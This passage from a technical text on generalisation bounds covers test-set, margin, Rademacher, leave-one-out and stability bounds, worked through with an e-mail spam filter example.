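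The test set can be much smaller than the training set. About 136 test messages give the same allowance as the standard form gives with 100,000 training messages. Matching the sharper bound of Leboeuf and colleagues takes about 1,000, because 20 mistakes in 1,000 also give a limit of 2.9%. The firm should set aside 1,000 of its 100,000 messages for testing rather than rely on a uniform bound, since this would hardly affect the training of a filter with 11 parameters. It can also compare several filters on the same test set if it applies the union bound. With 100,000 test messages, comparing 1,000 filters instead of testing one raises the allowance only from 0.0039 to 0.0070.

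Holding out data is a greater disadvantage when labels are scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measures this for language models adapted to judge text, comparing test-set limits with PAC-Bayes limits. PAC-Bayes limits use all the training data and increase with how far training moves the model from a starting point fixed in advance. The held-out share ranged from 0.1% to 50%. At small shares, the PAC-Bayes limit was lower on all four benchmarks, by up to 0.27. The test-set limit became lower at a share of about 10% on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, while on the fourth the two limits stayed within 0.03 of each other.

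Gorriz finds a similar effect in simulations with small samples that contain several subgroups. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, which can leave too few members of a rare subgroup to train on. A corrected training error can then give a tighter valid limit than cross-validation does. The advantage disappears once the sample is large enough.

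## From training points to unseen points: margins and an intermediate loss

The bounds in the previous section depend on the number of training mistakes but not on the size of the scores. The e-mail filter's mean squared loss of 0.02 means that most training messages have margins close to 1, so a small change in the weights would not change their predicted labels. Filters with nearly equal weights therefore agree on these messages, and a bound that uses the size of the scores should not have to count those filters separately.

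A proof that uses this fact needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights w. The 0-1 loss jumps from 1 to 0 at margin 0, so an arbitrarily small change in w can alter it. Squared loss changes gradually, but it grows without limit as the margin moves away from 1, so a few unseen points with extreme scores can dominate its average.

### The ramp loss

The ramp loss avoids both problems. For a chosen width γ > 0 it equals

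- 1 if m ≤ 0,
- 1 − m/γ if m lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if m ≥ γ.

Its value never exceeds 1, and its slope is never steeper than 1/γ. It is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every point, and it is zero wherever the margin is γ or more. Hence

0-1 error ≤ average ramp loss ≤ fraction of points with margin below γ.

A proof can apply the first inequality to the population and the second to the training points. This leaves only the difference between the two averages of the ramp loss to bound. The ramp loss is hard to minimise because it is not convex, but the firm doesn't need to minimise it, since it still trains its filter by least squares and uses the ramp loss only to derive the limit.

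### Rademacher complexity

The number of labellings no longer measures the size of the class well, because the ramp loss takes a continuous range of values. Rademacher complexity measures instead how closely the class can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each training point, and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the result. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is

E max_f (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ),

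where the maximum is over the functions in the class. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its scores agree with the coins only by chance. A class that can produce every pattern of scores ±1 on the training points has complexity 1.

For linear scores with ‖w‖ ≤ B, the sum is w·(Σ σᵢxᵢ), and its maximum is B times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ. The average squared length of that vector is Σ ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms σᵢσⱼxᵢ·xⱼ average to zero. If every input has norm at most 1, the average length is therefore at most √n, and the complexity is at most

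B√n/n = B/√n.

For the e-mail filter this is 5/316 = 0.0158. The number of features does not appear in the formula.

### The bound and its proof

Let G be the largest amount by which the population ramp loss exceeds the training ramp loss, over all weight vectors with norm at most B. The proof bounds G in four steps:

1. Replacing one training point changes the training average by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such quantities, shows that G exceeds its expected value by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.
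2. The expected value of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. As in the proof for VC bounds, one introduces a second sample and tosses coins to swap pairs of points. Each of the two samples contributes one complexity.
3. The complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins. This is the contraction step. Fix all the coins except one, write A(w) for the rest of the sum, and write r for the ramp loss. Averaging over the remaining coin gives half the maximum, over two weight vectors w and v, of A(w) + A(v) + r(m(w)) − r(m(v)). The difference between the ramp losses is at most |m(w) − m(v)|/γ. The absolute value makes no difference to the maximum, because w and v can trade places. The result is the same expression with m/γ in place of r(m). Repeating this for every coin proves the claim.
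4. The margins are yᵢ(w·xᵢ), and a fair coin multiplied by a label is still a fair coin. Their complexity is therefore the same as that of the scores, at most B/√n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every w with norm at most B therefore satisfies

0-1 error ≤ training ramp loss + 2B/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) trace this use of the ramp loss to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) and the contraction step to Ledoux and Talagrand (1991).

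### What squared-loss training guarantees

A small squared loss on the training points limits the training ramp loss. If γ is below 1, every point with margin below γ has a squared loss above (1 − γ)². If the mean squared loss is ε, at most a fraction ε/(1 − γ)² of the points have a margin below γ.

Suppose the firm fixed γ = 0.4 before seeing the data. Then at most 0.02/0.36, or 5.6%, of the training messages have a margin below 0.4. The table compares the resulting limit with the one we get by applying the same proof to the squared loss and then using the simple inequality between 0-1 error and squared risk. Both limits hold with 95% confidence.

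| Term | Through the ramp loss | Through the squared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training messages | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Complexity of the class | 0.079 | 0.379 |
| Random variation between samples | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Limit on the 0-1 error | about 0.138 | about 0.54 |

The complexity term is 2 × 0.0158 times the steepest slope of the loss. That slope is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the ramp loss, but 12 for squared loss, because a margin of −5 is possible. The last term is proportional to the range of the loss, which is 1 for the ramp loss and 36 for squared loss. The bound obtained through the squared risk is therefore above 1/2, the error rate of coin tossing, even though its training loss is smaller.

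The first term in the ramp column can be smaller. If γ is at most ½, then for m between 0 and γ

1 − m/γ ≤ 1 − 2m ≤ (1 − m)²,

so the ramp loss never exceeds the squared loss. The average ramp loss on the training messages is then at most 0.02, and the limit falls to 10.3% at γ = 0.4 and 8.7% at γ = 0.5. The firm can also calculate the average ramp loss from the filter's scores, which may give a still lower number.

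A wider ramp reduces the complexity term but may increase the training term. The firm cannot simply wait until after training and pick the γ that gives the lowest limit, but it can pick from ten values listed in advance if it uses a union bound. This raises the last term only from 0.0039 to 0.0051.

For 11 parameters, these limits are well above the 2.9% from the sharpest counting bound. But if the filter had 100,000 features, with the same norm limits and training loss, the margin bound would still be 13.8%, whereas the counting bounds would give no information.

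### How much of the cost is due to squared loss

Most of the 0.54 comes from allowing for the worst possible inputs. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, obtain much better bounds for Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on a few projections. They use the Moreau envelope of a loss, a smoothed version whose value at score s is the minimum over u of

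loss(u) + λ(u − s)².

Apart from a correction for the few projections, they show that the envelope's population average is at most the training loss plus λC²/n. Here C is roughly B times the root-mean-square length of the inputs. The envelope of squared loss is the squared loss multiplied by λ/(1 + λ). Substituting this and choosing the best λ gives

squared risk ≤ (√ε + C/√n)².

With ε = 0.02, C = 5 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.025. The firm can't use this number because yes-or-no e-mail features are not Gaussian, but it shows that squared loss need not lead to a loose bound when extreme scores are rare. For losses with a limited slope, the same method halves the complexity term, which for the ramp loss would fall from 0.079 to about 0.040.

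### From the first margin bounds to a tight one

Researchers usually state margin bounds for weight vectors of norm 1, so that the margin is a distance. Let ρ be the required distance from the boundary, and let q be the fraction of training points that are on the wrong side or closer than ρ. For the e-mail filter with γ = 0.4 and a weight vector of norm 5, ρ is 0.4/5 = 0.08 and q is at most 0.056.

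Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds in 1999. Bartlett and Mendelson removed the logarithms in 2002 with the Rademacher argument above, but their bound does not improve when q is small, although classifiers with few small-margin training points should be easier to certify. In 2003 McAllester proved a bound whose main term shrinks with q, and in 2020 Grønlund and colleagues removed an unnecessary term. Both of these later results brought back a factor of ln n.

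Larsen and Schalburg remove that factor. For inputs of norm at most 1, they prove that there is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w and every ρ from 1/√n to 1 satisfy

0-1 error ≤ q + c(√(q(ln(e/q)/(ρ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eρ²n)/(ρ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n).

Because this holds for every ρ at once, nobody has to choose the margin in advance. The table shows how much each of the five bounds adds to q when n = 100,000 and ρ = 0.08. It sets all unknown constants to 1 and omits the terms with δ, so the numbers show how the formulas compare but are not valid bounds.

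| Bound | Amount added to q | At q = 0.056 | At q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor | √(ln²n/(ρ²n)), without the root if q = 0 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | √(1/(ρ²n)) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| McAllester | √(q ln n/(ρ²n)) + ln n/(ρ²n) + √(ln n/n) | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | √(q ln n/(ρ²n)) + ln n/(ρ²n) | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | √(q ln(e/q)/(ρ²n)) + ln(eρ²n)/(ρ²n) | 0.030 | 0.012 |

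Up to the constant, no further improvement is possible. Grønlund and colleagues had already shown that for almost any ρ and any target fraction τ, there is a population on which, with constant probability, some linear rule has q ≤ τ and a population error of at least

q + c′(√(τ ln(e/τ)/(ρ²n)) + ln(ρ²n)/(ρ²n)),

where c′ is another constant. Any better bound must therefore use more than the margin, q, n and δ. The theorem settles how the error can depend on these quantities, but it doesn't give the firm a number because it leaves c unspecified.

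### Rounding the classifier at random

Larsen and Schalburg's proof replaces the infinite set of weight vectors with a finite one, using a method that Grønlund and colleagues had adapted from earlier work on voting classifiers:

1. Multiply the weights and the inputs by a random Gaussian matrix that maps them into k dimensions. This changes an inner product by more than a small multiple of ρ only with probability about e^(−cρ²k), for some constant c.
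2. Round each coordinate of the new weight vector at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, so that its expected value stays the same. Almost always, the result is one of about e^(ck) possible vectors.
3. Apply a union bound to these vectors. Its cost depends on k instead of the original number of features.
4. Compare the original and rounded classifiers. A point at distance ρ on the correct side usually stays at least ρ/2 from the boundary, and a misclassified point rarely gets that far onto the correct side.

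The older proof added the probability of a rounding failure to the bound. Making that probability negligible required k to be about ln(ρ²n)/ρ², which produced the extra logarithm. Larsen and Schalburg observe that rounding causes failures on both the training points and the population, so most of the effect cancels. They change the inputs to have the same length, so that the chance of a failure depends only on a point's original margin. They can then smooth this chance, as a function of the margin, in the way the ramp loss smooths the 0-1 loss, and use the contraction step to bound what remains after the cancellation. A smaller k, about ln(e/q)/ρ², is therefore enough.

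This also explains why the margin does not help the e-mail filter much. With ρ = 0.08, 1/ρ² is about 156, so the random matrix would map 11 numbers to more than 156. But if the filter had 100,000 features, the matrix would greatly reduce the dimension.

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that take a weighted vote among finitely many simple rules.

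### Hinge and logistic loss without a limit on the inputs

The first step of the Rademacher proof needs a bounded loss. The ramp loss is bounded, but the hinge and logistic losses are not when inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Gaussian inputs can. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Binary Linear Classification via Isoperimetry* (Nakakita, 2025) replaces boundedness with an isoperimetric property of the data, under which any function that changes slowly as the data move is close to its average with high probability. The largest gap between population and training risk is such a function if the slope of the loss is limited.

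Consider inputs whose distribution is symmetric about zero, a loss whose slope is at most 1, and weight vectors of norm at most B without a constant term. The expected value of the largest gap is at most

2B√(V/n),

where V is the sum of the mean squares of the features. If the label probabilities have no constant offset either, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap exceeds its expected value by at most

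B√(2K ln(1/δ)/n).

For Gaussian inputs with logistic label probabilities, K can be the largest variance in any direction. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, B = 1 and n = 100,000, the first expression is 0.2 and the second is 0.008. If the variances fall off quickly enough to sum to only 10, the first becomes 0.02, even with a million features. The ratio V/K, called the effective rank, therefore matters more than the number of features.

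Nakakita also gives bounds for labels with an offset, with separate bounds for weak and strong offsets and for weak and strong dependence on the inputs. Some of these bounds grow with the offset, but that may be an artefact of the proof. In simulations with 500 points and 500 features, changing the offset and the strength of the dependence left the variance of the estimated gap about the same. The theorem does not cover squared loss because its slope is unbounded when the inputs are unbounded.

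Nakakita bounds the excess 0-1 error using the conversions of Zhang and of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which take the square root of the excess risk for logistic loss but not for hinge loss. The hinge conversion is better, but it may apply to a larger excess risk, because if the true label probabilities are logistic, a linear rule can reach the lowest possible logistic risk but not the lowest possible hinge risk. This result compares the classifier's error with that of the Bayes rule, while the ramp bound limits the trained classifier's error directly.

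### When margin bounds are empty

With far more parameters than data, a classifier can have a large margin on every training point and still predict poorly. Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether margin bounds reflect this by training support vector machines on 32 points and increasing the number of features. They used independent features of equal variance, for which adding features raises the test error, and a second kind, for which adding features lowers it. In both cases the bound stayed above 100% and the margin grew, so the margin did not indicate which classifier was good.

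A short calculation shows why. Suppose every training margin is exactly 1, as it is when every point is a support vector. Adding up the margins gives

n = w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

In high dimensions the inputs are often almost orthogonal, so the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is close to √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²). The complexity term for a ramp of width 1, 2‖w‖√(Σ‖xᵢ‖²)/n, is then at least about 2, or 200%. A wider ramp, of width γ, does not help, because the training ramp loss becomes 1 − 1/γ and the complexity term is at least about 2/γ, so their sum is at least about 1 + 1/γ. The bound can be useful only if the vectors yᵢxᵢ align enough to make their sum much longer than √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²).

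Margin bounds can also misrepresent the effect of sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on the MNIST digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two well-known margin bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data reduced the error by about a quarter and increased the bounds by 60% or more. The bounds grew because they depend on the norms of the weights, which increased with the sample size. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

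### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself, though a better measure of complexity might fix particular bounds. Inputs in their linear example have a few signal features and D noise features. The signal part of an input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each feature, so its squared length is about 32. One pass of a simple gradient method gives signal weights 2nu and noise weights equal to the sum, over the training inputs, of yᵢ times the noise part.

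The signal adds 2nu·2u = 4 to every margin. On a new point, the noise adds a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies about 0.004% of new points. On a training point, the noise also adds the squared length of that point's own noise, about 32, so the margin is about 36.

If we reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the labels, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed point wrong. But the reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

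This makes any two-sided uniform bound uninformative, meaning one that limits the gap between training and population error in both directions. Such a bound can exclude a small fraction δ of possible data sets, but the excluded data sets must be the same for every classifier. If δ is at most ¼, the bound covers both the data set and its reversal for at least half of all data sets. It must then hold for a classifier trained on one data set and evaluated on its reversal, where its error is 100% although its population error is almost zero. The gap permitted by the bound must therefore be close to 1, even if the class contains only good classifiers that the algorithm produces.

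Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the new points, although its error on ordinary test data was low and fell as the training sample grew.

They acknowledge an important limit to this argument. On the reversed data, the sample error is higher than the population error. A certificate only has to rule out a population error higher than the sample error, so a one-sided bound could still work. They reply that existing methods give two-sided bounds, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one direction, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their results do not rule out useful bounds for training with an explicit penalty on the weights.

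### Replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the method to a substitute classifier g in place of the trained classifier h. They split the gap into three parts, each taken on average:

err(h) − err_S(h) = [err(h) − err(g)] + [err(g) − err_S(g)] + [err_S(g) − err_S(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. In the example above, g could keep the signal weights and set the noise weights to zero. The middle part is then small because g has few parameters, and we can bound the first part by calculating the effect of the noise directly. For a related example, Negrea and colleagues average over classifiers retrained on partly redrawn data. For regression, they use the interpolator fitted to noiseless labels. These proofs work, but part of the criticism still holds, because uniform convergence explains only g and we still need a separate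 argument for why h is similar to g.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead considers only predictors that fit the given sample perfectly. This excludes the classifier trained on the original data when the sample is the reversed data set, so that data set is no longer an obstacle. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the paper proves that a bound based on the norm can explain benign overfitting in some settings. Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to support vector machines with the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², and prove that the risk under this loss approaches its minimum if the variances meet certain conditions.

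Neither result covers the case where classification succeeds and regression fails. In that case the squared hinge risk approaches 1, as the squared risk does, so no upper bound on either can show that the 0-1 error is small. Nakakita's bounds apply with more features than points if V is much smaller than n, but they do not explain how a classifier can fit noisy labels and still classify unseen points well. If label noise keeps the population risk well above zero, the bounds imply that no weight vector of limited norm can have a training risk near zero.

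A uniform bound must cover even the worst classifier in the class, which may be very unusual. Chen and El Alaoui's theorem about typical perfect fits also holds when every training point must reach a margin fixed in advance, so the worst classifier can be far from typical even then.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks, and cite both negative and encouraging results. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest instead studying algorithmic stability, which concerns how much the trained classifier changes when one training point changes.

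## From training points to unseen points: leaving one out

A uniform bound has to cover every classifier in the class, including those the training algorithm would never produce, whereas the leave-one-out error depends only on classifiers the algorithm does produce. To compute it, one removes a training point, trains on the others, checks whether the resulting classifier classifies the removed point correctly, and repeats this for every point. The leave-one-out error is the fraction of points misclassified when removed.

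Each check is fair because the removed point was not used in training. But the n checks are not independent, since any two of the training sets share all but one of their points.

### An identity for the average

The expected leave-one-out error on n points equals the expected population error after training on n − 1 points. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, and Worrell, in *Margin Theory*, give essentially this proof:

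1. Draw n points independently and remove one. The others are an ordinary sample of n − 1 points, and the removed point is a fresh draw from the same population. The probability of a mistake on it is therefore the expected error after training on n − 1 points.
2. This holds whichever point one removes. The leave-one-out error is the average of n such checks, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the checks depend on one another.

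The identity holds exactly for every loss and training algorithm. Training on 99,999 messages instead of 100,000 makes almost no difference to the firm, so we only need to find the leave-one-out error.

### A formula for least squares

For least squares, a formula gives the leave-one-out error from a single fit, so 100,000 separate fits are not needed. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, trace the formula to Stone in 1974.

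Under least squares, every fitted score is a weighted sum of the training labels. The leverage h_i of a point is the weight of its own label in its own score. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, then, as *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) defines it,

h_i = x_i·(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i.

Leverages lie between 0 and 1. Let f be the fit to all n points and g the fit without point i.

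1. Put point i back, but change its label from y_i to g(x_i). The function g is still the least-squares fit, because it has the lowest possible loss on the other points and no loss on this one.
2. So f and g are fits to the same inputs, with labels that differ only at point i. Changing that label by g(x_i) − y_i changes the fitted score there by h_i times as much, which gives g(x_i) = f(x_i) + h_i(g(x_i) − y_i).
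3. Rearranging gives y_i − g(x_i) = (y_i − f(x_i))/(1 − h_i).

The left-out residual is therefore the training residual divided by 1 − h_i. Multiplying both sides by y_i turns residuals into margins:

left-out margin = (m_i − h_i)/(1 − h_i).

If h_i is below 1, the denominator is positive, so the classifier gets the left-out point wrong exactly when

m_i ≤ h_i.

A training mistake has m_i ≤ 0, so it is always a left-out mistake too. The other left-out mistakes are points whose margin is positive but no larger than their leverage. The full fit classifies these points correctly only because their labels were in the training data.

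For the four points from the earlier example, the leverage is ¼ + (x − 2.5)²/77:

| x | Label | Margin | Leverage | Left-out margin | Left-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.545 | 0.409 | 0.23 | right |
| 0 | −1 | 0.390 | 0.331 | 0.09 | right |
| 1 | +1 | −0.234 | 0.279 | −0.71 | wrong |
| 10 | +1 | 1.169 | 0.981 | 9.67 | right |

The leave-one-out error is one in four, the same as the training error. A direct calculation agrees with the last row. Without the point at x = 10, the fit is f(x) = x − 1/3, which gives that point a score of 9.67.

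The squared loss, by contrast, rises from an average of 0.53 on the training points to 19.9 when each point is left out in turn, almost entirely because of the point at x = 10. A point with high leverage can dominate the average squared loss, but it can add at most one mistake to the classification error count.

### Adding up the leverages

The leverages sum to p, the number of parameters, so fewer than p/γ points can have a leverage above γ. A left-out mistake needs either a margin of at most γ or a leverage above γ. Hence

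leave-one-out error ≤ fraction of points with margin at most γ + p/(nγ).

To apply this to the e-mail filter, we have to assume that the limit of 5 on the norm does not affect the fit, either to all the messages or with any one left out. At γ = 0.1, a training loss of 0.02 means that at most 0.02/0.81, or 2.47%, of the messages can have a margin of 0.1 or less. The second term is 11/10,000, or 0.11%, so the leave-one-out error is at most about 2.6%.

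A more direct argument does without γ. At a left-out mistake, 1 − m_i is at least 1 − h_i, so the squared loss is at least (1 − h_i)², which is at least 1 − 2h_i. Adding this up over all left-out mistakes gives

leave-one-out error ≤ mean squared loss + 2p/n.

For the filter this is 0.02 + 0.00022, or 2.02%. The bound on the training error was 2%, so leaving points out adds almost nothing to the bound when there are 11 parameters and 100,000 messages.

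The limits in the previous two sections hold with 95% confidence for the filter that the firm has trained. The 2.02% is a limit on a number computed from the firm's own messages, and the identity links that number to the population error only on average over samples. If the training loss were at most 0.02 on every sample of this size, the expected population error would be at most 2.02%. By Markov's inequality, at least 95% of samples would then give a filter with an error below 40.4%, which is a much weaker guarantee than the 2.9% from the sharpest counting bound.

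### When every leverage is 1

The minimum-norm interpolator fits every training label exactly, whatever the labels are. Each fitted score therefore equals the point's own label, so every leverage is 1 and every residual is 0. The formula becomes 0/0, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out. They replace it with one that uses the matrix K of inner products x_i·x_j, which can also be a kernel matrix. The interpolator is w = Σ βⱼxⱼ, where the coefficients solve Kβ = y, and the left-out residual is

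β_i/(K⁻¹)_ii.

The denominator has a geometric meaning. Let u be the part of x_i that is perpendicular to all the other inputs, and let s_i be its length. Then 1/(K⁻¹)_ii = s_i². Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, give a geometric argument that leads to the formula:

1. Let v be the interpolator without point i. Removing the part of w that is perpendicular to the other inputs does not change its scores on them. What remains fits their labels and lies in their span, where there is only one such vector, so it must be v.
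2. The perpendicular part of w is β_i u, because only x_i contributes to it. Hence w = v + β_i u.
3. Taking the inner product with x_i gives y_i = v·x_i + β_i s_i², so the left-out residual is β_i s_i².

The left-out margin is therefore 1 − y_iβ_i s_i², so the left-out prediction is wrong when y_iβ_i s_i² is at least 1. The left-out margin is below 1 exactly when y_iβ_i is positive. This explains Hsu and colleagues' rule that every point is a support vector when all the left-out margins are below 1.

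For example, take the points (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), both labelled +1. The coefficients are 0.75 and 0.5, and the squared lengths s_i² are 0.8 and 1. The left-out margins are therefore 0.4 and 0.5, so the prediction for each left-out point is correct.

### Algorithmic stability

The leverage shows how much a least-squares fit depends on one label. Algorithmic stability is a similar idea for any training algorithm. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call an algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on any possible point by at most β. If the loss lies between 0 and M, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

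population loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap between the loss on training points and the loss on unseen points. The expected gap is at most 2β, because training points differ from unseen ones only in that the algorithm has seen them. Replacing one training point changes the gap by at most 4β + M/n. The bound is useful when β falls in proportion to 1/n. It includes no measure of the size of the class, since only the classifiers that the algorithm produces matter.

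The theorem is useless when applied directly to the 0-1 loss. β is the largest change in the loss over all training sets and all points, and the 0-1 loss can change only by 0 or 1, so β is 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same classifier. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) gives the reason. Some training sets must lie on the boundary between those that lead to different outputs, and changing a single point there can flip a prediction.

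Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore measure the stability of the score. If removing a training point changes every score by at most β, it changes the ramp loss of width γ by at most β/γ. They apply the theorem to the ramp loss, with M = 1. The 0-1 error is never above the average ramp loss, so the theorem's upper bound on the average ramp loss also holds for the 0-1 error.

Plain least squares is not uniformly stable, because in some training sets a point has a leverage close to 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise the training loss. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the mean loss makes the fit stable. If every input has norm at most 1, no leverage then exceeds 1/(1 + nλ).

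The loss still affects how stable the scores are. With λ = 0.04, the fitted weights have norm at most 5, because larger weights would have a higher penalised loss than zero weights. Removing one of the 100,000 training messages then changes any score by at most 0.0015 under squared loss and 0.000125 under hinge loss. The limit for squared loss is 12 times larger because its slope can reach 12 at scores between −5 and 5, while the slope of hinge loss never exceeds 1. At γ = 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem adds 0.20 to the training ramp loss for hinge loss and 2.3 for squared loss. The bound for squared loss is therefore above 1 and doesn't limit the error rate. A larger penalty would reduce both added terms, but it would also shrink the scores and so raise the training ramp loss.

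Stability can also help to choose among models that fit the training data perfectly. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) shows that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises a bound on how much leaving out one point changes the loss.

### How far a single estimate can be off

The leave-one-out error is right on average, but it can be far from the population error on a particular sample. Kearns and Ron give an example in which all inputs are identical, each label is a fair coin toss, and the algorithm predicts the majority label. Every classifier has a population error of 50%. If the sample has equal numbers of each label, removing a point puts its label in the minority, so the algorithm gets every left-out point wrong and the leave-one-out error is 100%. With 100 points this happens in about 8% of samples, and the probability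 falls only as 1/√n.

In a second, more extreme example, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, where N is even, and all have the same label. The algorithm chooses its rule from the sum of the training inputs, and every rule it can choose errs on half the population. The prediction for a left-out point depends only on the sum of the other inputs plus that point. This total is the same whichever point is left out, so the predictions are all equal and the leave-one-out error is either 0% or 100%. It averages 50%, as the identity requires, but in any one sample it is 50 percentage points away from the true error.

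For algorithms that minimise the 0-1 error on the training points, Kearns and Ron prove what they call a sanity-check bound, meaning that the leave-one-out error cannot be much less reliable than the training error. In a class of VC dimension d, the leave-one-out error differs from the population error by at most

8√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)/δ

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 11, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 6.4, so it gives no information. The division by δ is costly, but the coin example shows that some such dependence is unavoidable in general. Bounds on the training error contain only the logarithm of 1/δ.

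Much better guarantees are possible if removing a point rarely changes a prediction. Let ε be the probability, over both the sample and a new point, that removing one training point changes whether the prediction on the new point is right. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the population error is at most

1/(2n) + 3ε.

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, proves a similar bound for a wider range of losses, with constants twice as large.

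This works well for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point. Removing a training point can change a prediction only if that point was the closest, so ε is at most 1/n. With 100,000 points, the population error is then at most 2.6 percentage points above the leave-one-out error with 95% confidence. No counting bound applies, because the rule can produce any labelling. Its training error is uninformative, since each training point is its own nearest neighbour. According to *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023), the leave-one-out error is a better guide than the training error for nearest neighbours and for bagging, which averages classifiers trained on random subsamples.

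For the penalised least-squares filter above, removing a training message can change a prediction only where the score is within 0.0015 of zero. If on average 0.01% of messages in the population score that close to zero, the allowance at 95% confidence is 7.8 percentage points. If none do, it is 1 point. The firm can't rule out such messages in advance, but it can estimate how common they are.

Bounds based on an average such as ε grow as a power of 1/δ. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) contrasts them with bounds from uniform stability, which grow only as log(1/δ) but require much more of the algorithm. A third approach uses a normal approximation. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) proves the first central limit theorem for leave-one-out estimates, under weak stability conditions, and shows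 how to estimate the variance from the data. If the conditions held and the filter got 2% of left-out messages wrong, the 95% upper limit would be about 2.07%, the same as with a test set of 100,000 messages. But these limits are exact only as n goes to infinity, and they apply to the average error of the n classifiers trained with one message left out, not to the error of the classifier the firm would use.

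In experiments, the leave-one-out estimate is often accurate. Bachmann and colleagues retrained only the last layer of four image networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, once with pretrained features and once with random ones. They used squared loss so that the formula applied. In these eight comparisons, leave-one-out accuracy differed from test accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. With a kernel that imitates an infinitely wide network, the two agreed closely from about 500 training images upwards, though the estimate varied more with smaller training sets.

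### Bounds for given data sets

All the guarantees so far assume that the points are independent draws from one population. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that such assumptions "cannot be verified even in principle". They start instead with two fixed data sets, one for training and one for testing, and look for bounds of the form

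loss on the new data ≤ loss on the training data + dissimilarity of the two data sets.

Probability enters only at the end, as one possible reason why the dissimilarity might be small.

Their first theorem concerns the minimum-norm interpolator. Let w be the interpolator for the training data and v the one for both data sets together. Let D² be the largest average of (a·x)² over the new inputs that any vector a of norm 1 can reach if a·x is zero at every training input. It is large when the new inputs vary in directions that the training inputs do not cover. Then

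average squared loss of w on the new data ≤ D²(‖v‖² − ‖w‖²).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Both v and w fit the training labels, so v − w gives every training input a score of zero. By the definition of D², its average squared score on the new inputs is at most D²‖v − w‖².
2. On the new inputs v gives each point its correct label, so that average is the squared loss of w.
3. The vector w is the shortest that fits the training data, so it is perpendicular to v − w. By Pythagoras, ‖v − w‖² = ‖v‖² − ‖w‖².

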